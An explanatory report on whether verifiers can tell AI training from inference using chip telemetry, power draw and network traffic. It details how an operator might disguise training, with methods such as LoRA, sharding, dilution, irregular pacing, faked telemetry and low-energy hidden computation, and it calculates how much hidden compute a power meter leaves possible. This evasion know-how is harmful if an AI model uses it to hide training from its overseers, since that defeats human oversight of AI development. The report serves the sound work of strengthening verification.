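# Disguising AI Training as Inference: How Well Workload Classifiers Hold Up Against a Cheater

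## What a workload classifier must decide, and against whom

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which software combines with an input to produce an output. Developers train the model to find good values for the weights, then use it, which is called inference or serving. Both jobs run on the same kind of chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and often in the same building. A workload classifier is a program that uses measurements, such as a chip's power draw or the traffic between machines, to decide whether a machine is training a model, serving one or doing something else, such as running a weather simulation.

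Demand for workload classifiers comes mostly from people who design rules for AI. Many of their proposals restrict training but leave serving largely unrestricted, so an outside verifier has to be able to tell the two apart, preferably without reading anybody's code or data. The verifier might be an inspectorate, a treaty partner or the cloud company that rents out the machines. Classifiers do well on jobs that nobody has tried to hide. But a developer with a reason to break the rules also has a reason to make training look like serving, and good results on cooperative users are weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against that developer.

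### Training steps, inference and fine-tuning

A language model trains in a long series of nearly identical training steps. Each one begins with a forward pass: the chips run a batch of text through the model, which yields a prediction for every next token (a word or piece of a word), and compute a score, the loss, for how far the predictions are from the real text. In the backward pass the chips work back through the model's layers and calculate, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This number is the weight's gradient. The optimizer update then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

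new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. A large run repeats the step many thousands of times, on thousands of chips that must keep their copies of the weights in agreement.

Inference runs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. In a language model, it has two phases. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and store intermediate results for later. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each new token. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as the forward pass in training does, while decode spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Inference therefore has no single pattern of hardware use, and a service with many users constantly mixes the two phases.

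*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides the training step in the same way and notes that inference lacks the last two phases. This extra work in training has physical effects that a classifier can look for.

Training a model from scratch, or pre-training, is usually the expensive part. A developer can also train a finished model further on a smaller data set, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each step has the same parts as a pre-training step. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and only B and A change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16 (the width of B), B and A together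 hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The forward pass still runs through the entire model and the backward pass through most of it, but the update at the end takes very little computation. This is a problem for a verifier, because Gargiulo and Kulp found the update to be the most recognizable part of a training step.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference. The model first generates many answers, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights according to how the answers scored. A verifier would have to classify the whole run as training even though long stretches of it are inference.

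### Rules that presuppose a classifier

The clearest official example is US Executive Order 14110, which was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated that such a run would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, running at 34% of their peak speed.

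A cloud company can make that sort of estimate from its own bills. A bill puts an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done, but it doesn't show what the computation was for. Over the same 90 days, those machines could have carried out one large training run, run a dozen smaller ones or served a chatbot. Heim and colleagues therefore separate compute accounting, which establishes how much computation a customer used, from workload classification, which establishes what kind.

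They want cloud providers to do both. Providers already record what hardware each customer rents and for how long, and they monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters healthy. Under the proposal, a provider would ask large customers to declare what they intend to run. Without looking at the customers' code, it would check the declarations with an automatic classifier and follow up where the classifier's confidence is low.

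A developer might avoid the reporting threshold by splitting a large run into pieces that each fall below it and renting the machines for each piece from a different company. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could catch this by adding up suspicious jobs across providers, and they name workload classification as a prerequisite. Under their deliberately crude rule, a job counts as training if its total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines all exceed set limits, and as potential training if any one of them does. They consider the rule hard to evade because a disguise can add activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. However, the rule measures capacity more than activity, so a large chatbot service on the same hardware would also trigger it. It could help a regulator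 choose whom to inspect, but a law that permits inference and restricts training needs a more precise rule.

Draft international agreements depend even more on the distinction between training and inference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let people keep using existing AI. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. Any concentration of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to be in a monitored facility, where the first step in monitoring is to determine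 whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a current draft that still sets its limits by training operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals of this type. Seven rely on inspectors in the building, and four add verification devices on or beside the chips. Where monitoring leaves doubt, they describe powering off the hardware and, as a last resort, shutting down the whole facility. They list workload classification among the methods that could make a complete shutdown unnecessary. On this view, the classifier mainly protects permitted work, because if nobody can show that a data center is running only inference, a strict treaty has to require its shutdown.

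No such treaty exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a much smaller measure, a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described the available verification mechanisms as varying in maturity.

### The tenant and the operator

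The difficulty of the classifier's job depends a good deal on who is cheating, and Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of cheater. One is a tenant, who rents machines and controls only the software that runs on them. The cloud provider, which in this case is also the verifier, controls the hardware, the host's operating system and the layer that divides a machine among customers. A tenant can lie about identity and purpose, but Heim and colleagues think it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing records. The provider also measures power, traffic and chip utilization with its own tools, so the tenant can change those readings only by changing the job, which would probably reduce its performance.

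An operator owns or runs the entire facility, and the verifier is then a regulator or a foreign government. The operator can reshape and reschedule jobs even more freely than a tenant can. It also controls the software that handles telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself. The operator could invent these readings, or replay a recording of permitted work while the chips train. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier helps against this, because its input would be false.

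Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware keeps the operator from switching off or altering the chip's counters and from feeding synthetic readings to the verifier. Software alone cannot guarantee either condition, so their results apply only once such hardware exists. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamp a current probe around the cables that power the chip, where the operator's software cannot reach it. The operator can then cheat only by reshaping the job or tampering with the probe by hand. Preventing that tampering requires secure equipment and probably a continuous presence on site.

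Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. The data center operator would be the natural party to verify a tenant's workload, but here the operator is either the suspect itself or its business partner, so this case should be grouped with those where the operator is the suspect.

The most capable cheaters are governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the cheater is a well-resourced state, so they think classifying workloads from power consumption and similar external measurements is likely to be difficult. They think it might become feasible if the verifier got temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labeled examples from the same machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International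 Agreements on AI*, also require verification to hold up against states determined to conceal violations. They expect that such states could get around technical checks on or near the chip until research makes substantial progress.

### Error rates, and what disguise does to them

A classifier can fail by missing training or by flagging permitted work as training. Its detection rate is the share of training observations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted-work observations it flags. An observation is a stretch of measurement that may last seconds or a whole day.

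Suppose a verifier collects 1,000 one-hour observations from a data center, 100 of training and 900 of serving. The classifier flags 95 of the training hours and 18 of the serving hours as training, so its detection rate is 95%, its false-alarm rate is 2%, and its overall accuracy is 97.7%. These are honest workloads, meaning that nobody has tried to change how they look to the verifier. Now suppose the operator switches to disguised training, which is training reshaped so that the classifier takes it for inference, and the classifier flags only 40 of the 100 training hours. The detection rate falls to 40%, but accuracy falls only to 92.2% because the classifier still labels 882 serving hours correctly, so someone who saw only the accuracy figure would think little had changed.

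The two error rates also trade off against each other. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs a probability of training, and the verifier chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for covert training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to set a high one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A detection rate is therefore meaningful only alongside its false-alarm rate. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) fix the false-alarm rate first and then report how much training their method detects.

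Researchers disagree about how many false alarms a verifier can tolerate. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be prohibitively high, given the consequences of a provider reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect too often than miss a dangerous run, and they think the burden would be modest because so few companies can pay for frontier training. Their argument weakens as more large clusters are used for inference, since each one could trigger a false alarm.

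The drop to 40% in the example is invented. A real figure would depend on the cheater's skill and, above all, knowledge. An adaptive adversary knows the detection method and designs the disguise against it. Some also have white-box access, meaning they know the classifier's internal workings and can look for its particular weaknesses. A classifier that catches nearly every clumsy disguise may miss most of those that such an adversary prepares, so a reported detection rate needs to specify which kind of adversary the classifier was tested against.

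Researchers recognized this problem well before they measured it. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that classification gets harder when a customer actively disguises a job, and compared such customers to bank customers who split up transactions to stay under a reporting limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025; first version July 2024) lists robustness to such gaming as an unsolved problem. Direct tests appeared only in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari published theirs in June. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate over all their data and between 43% and 87% accurate on the hardest disguised jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp followed in September with tests using their current probe, and Kimpson and colleagues in October with tests using simulated power readings for a whole facility.

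## What training must do that serving need not

How well a disguise can work depends on which physical traces of training the operator can remove. Some traces are unavoidable in any large gradient-based training run. Others come from practices that engineers adopt because they make training faster or cheaper, and an operator with something to hide could abandon those practices. The operator would then need more machine time to process the same number of training tokens, or more tokens to reach the same model quality.

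| Signature | Status | What would remove it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Necessary in practice | Estimating gradients from forward passes alone | Prohibitive for large models |
| Stored activations | Customary | Recomputing them | About a third more operations |
| Optimizer state | Customary | A simpler update rule | Usually a learning cost |
| Optimizer update | Necessary | Nothing, though it can become rarer or smaller | A learning cost, or limits on what the model can learn |
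| Synchronization between chips | Necessary for any run too big for one chip | Nothing, though it can become rarer | Usually a learning cost |
| Regular cadence | Customary | Uneven pacing | Idle chips |

### The backward pass

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4, because the chips do one round of multiplications to carry the error signal back through each layer and another to find the gradients of the layer's parameters. Training therefore takes about 6. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to serve a token and 420 billion to train on one.

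Developers use the same rule in their own accounts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 23.4 billion of its parameters per token and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

In principle, a developer can find a gradient without a backward pass by nudging each weight and checking how the loss changes. But an exact gradient would take an extra forward pass for every weight, so a model with 70 billion weights would need 70 billion extra passes per step. Nudging all the weights at once in random directions takes far fewer passes, but the estimate is so noisy that a large model would need vastly more steps.

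Training can't easily avoid the backward pass, but detecting it is difficult because it consists of matrix multiplications much like those in the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves from memory, could separate the two. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried on an H100, 101 (35%) fell inside the range typical of training, and some prefill jobs matched training almost exactly.

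Scher and Thiergart suggest looking at the direction of data flow instead. If one group of chips holds a model's early layers and another holds the later ones, inference sends bulk data only forward, so network equipment could block bulk transfers in the other direction. Generation must return each chosen token to the first layer, but that takes only a few bytes, while the error signal that training sends back for each token takes thousands of numbers. The idea would probably require custom equipment, and Scher and Thiergart say it's unclear how easily an operator could get around it.

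### What the chips have to hold in memory

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB when it serves users. Training needs much more. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. A common recipe stores, for each weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy of the weight
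- 8 bytes for the two running averages

That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 1.12 TB in all. Reflection AI likewise trained Beam mostly with 16-bit weights, 32-bit master copies and 32-bit optimizer states. A server with eight H200 chips has 1.13 TB of memory, so the training state alone would nearly fill it. The same server could hold eight copies of the model for inference.

Several ordinary techniques make the eightfold gap harder to detect by narrowing it or moving it somewhere else. With LoRA, only the added weights need gradients and optimizer state. If there are 350 million of them, 0.5% of the original number, their state takes 5.6 GB, and the total falls from 1.12 TB to about 146 GB.

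Sharding divides the same total among more chips. Spread over 64 chips, 1.12 TB comes to 17.5 GB each, which is also what each chip holds when eight of them serve the same model. Sharding adds network traffic, because Reflection AI's chips collect weights from each other during the forward pass and combine gradients during the backward pass.

Offloading moves part of the state into the host computer's ordinary memory. The master copies and running averages take up 840 GB of the 1.12 TB, so moving them leaves 280 GB on the chips. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that offloads its optimizer state whenever the chips are generating text, simply to free up memory. Offloaded data has to cross the link between host and chip, where a verifier might notice it. Traffic on that link is one of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry.

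The operator could also cut the state to 560 GB by switching to an optimizer that keeps no running averages, but language models usually learn more slowly that way.

All these totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs. The chips can discard activations and recompute them for the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model adds roughly one forward pass, so training takes 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Reflection AI did not need recomputation in pre-training but used it throughout its reinforcement learning, where the texts were much longer.

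Serving also fills a chip's memory, because an inference server keeps intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and operators give these results as much of the remaining memory as they can. Full memory is therefore weak evidence of training. Numerical precision doesn't reliably distinguish training from serving either. Scher and Thiergart point out that Inflection AI had already trained a large model with 8-bit numbers by 2023.

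### The update, synchronization and cadence

Training by definition changes a model's weights, so no disguise can eliminate the weight update. Scher and Thiergart consider watching for changed weights in a chip's memory but don't know how a verifier would implement this or how reliable it would be.

The update takes very little arithmetic. If a batch contains 4 million tokens, the forward and backward passes perform 24 million operations per weight, and the update adds perhaps a dozen. The update stands out in Gargiulo and Kulp's current measurements because the chip is mostly moving data through memory and draws less current than during the rest of the step. It lasts longer when each chip has more state to process, so LoRA and sharding both shorten it. Larger batches make updates less frequent, but batches beyond a certain size waste training tokens.

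Training a large model is split across many chips because one would be too slow, and those chips need to synchronize. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, which would have taken one GPU 368 years at the same rate. Chips training the same model have to share their updates, though some training methods let them do so much less often. Chips that serve a large model together also exchange data constantly, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic within a server can distinguish training from serving. Traffic between servers is a better signal, because a full set of 16-bit gradients for the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB, while a text service needs to pass only a few bytes per token to the outside world.

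Training's regular rhythm, by contrast, is a by-product of efficiency. In a synchronous run, every chip waits for the slowest one before the next step, so engineers try to make every step take the same time. Reflection AI turned off Python's automatic memory cleanup, which had been interrupting machines at different moments, and ran it on all of them together every 50 steps. The mathematics of training doesn't require regular steps, so an operator willing to leave chips idle could make the steps as uneven as it liked.

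Scher and Thiergart guessed in 2024 that adding about 20% to the cost of training might be enough to make its chip utilization look like that of inference, and considered this affordable for a state. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a larger overhead when they tried four ways of reshaping training on a single H200. Training speed fell by between 28.1% and 69.3%, so the same number of tokens took 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A government might still accept this for a run it badly wanted, but it would need many more chips or much more time.

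### The argument from energy

Rahman and Tajdari think one signature will survive any disguise. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training on a token takes a forward and a backward pass, and the backward pass involves twice as much computation as the forward pass.
2. Computation takes energy, so training on a token uses about three times as much energy as serving one.
3. A cheater can shift this energy around or train on fewer tokens, but cannot eliminate the extra computation and still update the weights.
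4. Energy use is therefore evidence that a cheater cannot suppress, provided the verifier can trust the readings.

The first step is right for full training but overstates the ratio for LoRA. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own, so the backward pass can skip half its operations. Training then takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, twice as many as a forward pass.

The second step is less certain, because energy use isn't simply proportional to the number of operations. To generate one token for one user, the chips have to read all 140 GB of weights. At the H200's memory speed of 4.8 TB per second, this takes 29 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds. Services therefore generate for many users at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. With 100 users, the reading time falls to 0.29 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.42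 milliseconds to train on a token at the chip's full speed. A chip draws less power while it waits for memory, but still a good deal. Training on a token could therefore take well under three times the energy of serving one, or even less energy than serving one, depending on how the service groups its users.

Suppose, though, that the ratio is exactly three. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because serving three tokens uses the same energy as training on one. If serving a token takes energy e, a facility that serves S tokens and trains on T uses

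E = eS + 3eT.

A meter gives the verifier only total energy use, E, which depends on both the number of tokens served and the number trained on. If training on a token takes three times as much energy as serving one, a facility that used enough energy in a day to serve 1,200 billion tokens may have done so, or it may have served 900 billion and trained on 100 billion. The verifier can tell these apart only with an independent count of the tokens served.

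Customer bills and outside network traffic might supply part of that count. But AI companies also use their own models to write code or produce data, which leaves no customer records. The verifier also needs to know e fairly well. If serving took a third more energy per token than the verifier assumed, 900 billion served tokens would account for the whole day's energy, with no training.

Scher and Thiergart run into a similar problem with compute accounting. They want operators to show that their verified work leaves too little chip time for a violation. However, chips may do more work than a job requires. In their example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recompute activations. To accept that explanation, a verifier has to be sure that the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations were recomputation.

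Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier relies on the argument less than one might expect. They added cumulative energy to its inputs during their red-team tests, but the two-stage version they propose to deploy discards absolute power levels so that it won't become tied to particular models and chips. It then distinguishes training from inference by the shape and rhythm of the readings, which are largely customary signatures.

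Because training takes about three times as much computation per token as serving, each token of training on a fully used chip displaces about three tokens of serving. Rahman and Tajdari tested dilution, in which training runs alongside a larger amount of inference, at ratios of up to 20 to 1. At 20 to 1, with batches of the same size, training gets 3 of every 23 operations, or 13%. They conclude that the economics don't work at frontier scale. This seems right for a cheater who has to make up inference work to run, but much less so for a company with a large chatbot business, whose customers pay for the inference.

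### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for a classifier because even an undisguised run looks mostly like inference. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation should be about a quarter of the computation. But it takes up far more than a quarter of the time, because decode is slow and the chips often have to wait for the longest answers.

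Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In their own tests, it took 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72%. It also presents a technique that makes generation 1.5 to 1.8 times faster, so generation's share of each step may fall as engineers speed it up.

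Generation also tends to get more hardware than training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using 20 servers for generation and 8 for training with a 32-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took about 14 times as much computation as training. *Maco-RL* (2026) is an exception, with 64 chips for training and 32 to 40 for generation.

The largest of these runs was Beam's, for which Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, more than twice the GPU time of pre-training. Between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated text for each one that trained, so around four-fifths of them were doing inference. Generating text therefore probably took more GPU time than all of pre-training.

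Those GPUs never ran a backward pass, so a perfect classifier attached to any of them would correctly label its workload as inference, even though the project was training a model. To detect the training, the verifier would have to find the other fifth or notice the link between the two groups.

That link may be the best clue, because the training chips regularly send new weights to the generating chips, and an ordinary service has little reason to replace its weights so often. A complete 16-bit copy of Beam is about 1 TB. But engineers are already shrinking this traffic to save time. Gholipour and colleagues list a method that makes the transfer about seven times faster, which relies on fewer than 2% of the weights changing in each step. Zarov and colleagues avoid the transfer by having every GPU alternate between generating and training with a single copy of the weights. Each chip then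 shows training, but only between stretches of generation.

Gholipour and colleagues also explain how generation for training differs from ordinary serving. The trainer has a whole batch of tasks at the start, while a public service has to respond to users as they arrive. In a synchronous run, the trainer cares about when the last answer is finished, not how long each one takes. A verifier might therefore look for chips that start work together and fall idle one by one. But a company running a model over a large pile of documents would produce much the same pattern, and asynchronous systems such as Reflection AI's blur it by starting new answers before the old ones are done. One system in the survey, ROSE, borrows idle chips from a fleet that serves customers.

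Anyone writing rules that restrict training has to decide how to count all this generation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* distinguishes between inference used to serve a finished model and inference used to make a better one, and predicts that the two will have different consequences for governance. A chip's readings show that it is generating text, but not which of these uses the text is for.

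The published tests of classifiers barely cover reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's list of workloads includes supervised training, training across several GPUs and LoRA, but not reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation (several batches per update). They made sure that every five-second training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update, whereas most five-second stretches of a long reinforcement learning run would contain none.

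## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

A verifier who can't tell training from serving might instead estimate from the electricity used how many operations the chips performed, subtract the ones the operator declared, and ask about the rest. Baker and colleagues sketched such a scheme in 2025. The verifier would multiply a chip's power at each moment by the number of operations it performs per joule, then add up the results. But operations per joule depend in complicated ways on the job and the state of the chip, and they warned that a reading might yield only several possible totals, one for each kind of work.

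In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how wide that range of totals is when the operator is trying to cheat. They find that a power meter alone rules out very little on an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU.

### Why one power trace fits many workloads

Their starting point is a simple model of a chip:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

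Overhead is the power a chip draws whether or not it computes, such as from leakage current. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The other 200 watts could come from 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or from 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The power trace would be the same, though the second case involves twice as much computation.

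The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy mostly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Shorter number formats switch fewer circuits, so an 8-bit multiplication uses less energy than a 16-bit one. Circuits also switch less when successive numbers have similar bits. Fetching data from farther away takes more energy. Energy per operation rises with the square of the supply voltage. Clock speed has no direct effect, since a faster clock raises power and operations per second in proportion, but chips generally need a higher voltage to run faster. The operator controls all of these factors, and an outside meter can't separate their effects.

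Other researchers have independently measured how the values in a computation affect power. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied matrices of a fixed size on an A100 and changed only the numbers in them. Power varied by up to 38%, while the running time for each number format stayed the same to within microseconds. They saw the same trends on the older V100 and the newer H100. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) attributes the effect to bit flips. According to the summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), that work found that an A100 drew 67% more power on random numbers than on a fixed value, while running about 4% slower.

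### The energy budget and the free machine time

Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as a number, β. It is the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the power trace, divided by what the machine could do in the same period at its published top speed for the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the operator might have hidden as much as half of that maximum.

Energy sets one limit. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared but not whether they were cheap or expensive. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any energy total up to the most expensive honest explanation. An operator who did the declared work cheaply can spend the difference on hidden work, along with whatever it saved on overhead. Dividing these savings by the energy cost of a hidden operation gives the most hidden work they could pay for:

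β ≤ [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ / F] / r_hidden.

Here h is the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible values for the energy a declared operation uses. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power, F is the machine's top speed in the declared format, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use.

Hidden work also needs machine time, which gives a second limit:

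β ≤ (1 − h) × γ,

where γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. On an A100, γ is 2 for hidden 8-bit work and declared 16-bit work, because the published peaks are 624 and 312 trillion operations per second.

Suppose the machine could perform 12 units of 16-bit work in the period and the operator declares 6. The declared work takes half the time, which leaves enough time for 12 units of 8-bit work. If the energy budget also allows that much, β is 1, and the hidden work is twice the declared work and equal to the most the machine could have done at 16 bits.

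β is whichever limit is lower. More declared work loosens the energy limit, because there is more legitimate consumption to hide behind, but it leaves less free time. A completely busy machine has a β of zero. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, Kimpson and colleagues quote β at the worst level of declared work, where the two limits meet.

### Measurements on an A100

To put numbers into the formula, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, values and data location. The most efficient combination used 0.79 picojoules per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much. Number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, values by a factor of 1.9, and data location by only 4%, although the team expects location to matter much more for jobs limited by memory access.

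For 16-bit work alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Overhead was uncertain by 41 watts, because an idle chip draws more power just after heavy work than when it is cold. To estimate how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers added increasing amounts of it to a fixed declared job in a ten-second window and measured how fast energy use rose. Their cautious estimate for 8-bit work was 0.51 picojoules per operation.

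With these figures, the worst case is **β = 1.16**, when the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. The power those operations draw can vary by about 143 watts, and the uncertain overhead brings the total to 184 watts. That would power about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak, and the remaining 58% of the time is just enough to run them.

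This result assumes that the verifier has both a power meter and confirmation that the declared work ran in 16-bit format. Without that confirmation, the verifier would have to allow for the full 25-fold range in energy use.

Kimpson and colleagues also ran cheating schedules on a second A100. They paired each schedule with an honest run that performed the same declared number of operations and used about the same energy. The most successful schedule hid computation equal to 41% of a machine's capacity, while its declared work took up 21.6%. Its energy stayed within the range that the verifier would have accepted, but the repeat that used the most energy was below the alarm threshold by only 0.86% of the honest average.

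At the same level of declared work, the formula allows 0.72. Part of the gap arises because β combines the values most favorable to the cheater, and perhaps no real schedule can achieve them all at once. Published peak speeds are also optimistic. The fastest 8-bit multiplications Kimpson and colleagues achieved ran at 308 trillion operations per second, about half the advertised rate. Using measured speeds for both formats lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91.

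β may overstate the threat for a more basic reason, which is that the cheapest operations in these experiments multiply zeros and so compute nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues measured parts of a real language model, run in 8-bit format on real text, each operation cost at least 2.5 picojoules, about five times as much. The hidden work in their best schedule cost 0.54 picojoules per operation. At the language model's price, the same energy would have covered about 0.09 of a machine rather than 0.41.

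The declared work has the same problem. Multiplying random numbers chosen to resemble a real model's data takes nearly as much power as multiplying the most demanding pattern in the tests, so an operator whose declared work has to be useful probably can't do it at the bottom of the power range.

The 1.16 figure could be too low because the computing platform didn't let Kimpson and colleagues set the clock speed, which stayed between 1.335 and 1.41 GHz during the main measurements. They estimate from general chip physics that voltage could change the energy used per operation by a factor of about 1.5, but their measured ranges don't include this effect. *GreenLLM* (2025) suggests that the effect matters. In its tests of prompt processing on an A100, energy use was lowest at around 1 GHz and rose again above about 1.1 to 1.2 GHz. An operator who slowed the clock might therefore save energy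 beyond what the 1.16 figure includes, although the declared work would then take longer and leave less time for anything else.

### What would narrow the range

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far β falls as the verifier learns more about the declared work or can assume more about the hidden work. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
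|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work to find its energy cost, knowing the original clock speed and data location | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the measured language model parts | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work removes nearly all the uncertainty about how much energy it used, but some remains because the verifier's chips differ a little from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a discrepancy of 0.05 picojoules per operation. This is reasonable for identical chips, since energy use on three other A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but they did not test other chip models. With a discrepancy of 0.2 picojoules, their stand-in for chips from a different manufacturer, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

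A larger obstacle is that the verifier has to know the clock speed at which the original work ran. Otherwise, the operator could have run the work at a lower voltage than the verifier's test assumes, and β would stay at about 1. A chip could report its own clock speed through protected hardware, the facility could lock all its clocks, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the frequency. None of these methods is ready to deploy for verification, so even the 0.34 figure applies only to a future verifier.

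The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on the assumption that a cheater's hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two configurations of a single layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation uses this much. If an operator found a way to do useful work with less energy per operation, the limit would rise again.

The last reduction in β, to **0.059**, comes from ruling out the low overhead of a cold chip, because a chip that is working throughout the period can't be cold. Most of the remaining β comes from uncertainty about overhead. If trusted equipment on site could report the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

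Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who can assume that hidden work runs in 16-bit format. This assumption lowers the original figure from 1.16 to 0.66, and the figure after re-running from 0.34 to 0.23. They justify the assumption by arguing that a cheater training a frontier model would very probably use 16-bit numbers, and that pre-training with 8-bit integers isn't a viable way to produce such a model.

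That assumption may be fair for an A100, but it looks poor for newer chips. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes pre-training a large model with a 4-bit floating-point format. When its developers switched copies of the model to 16-bit training at three points in the run, the average difference in training loss was below 0.4%. Shorter formats can make hidden training faster and reduce its energy use, which loosens both limits on β.

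### From one chip to a compliance decision

All these values of β assume that the verifier has a perfect power meter that the operator can't tamper with. Random noise matters little because it averages out over a long period, but a calibration error would not average out. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, which was acceptable in a laboratory where nobody had a reason to falsify it. A meter on the power cable would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make the overhead more uncertain and increase β.

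The other assumption is that the declared work really ran. A power meter can't establish this, and an operator who skipped the declared work could use all the energy allotted to that work for other computation.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole data center, where the operator could also choose how to divide declared and hidden work among thousands of chips. A rough calculation shows why even a small β might be too large. At their published 16-bit peak, 10,000 A100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the single-chip β of 0.059 carried over, the operator could hide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ of those operations, more than the 10²⁴ at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. With a β of 1.16, the operator could hide 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

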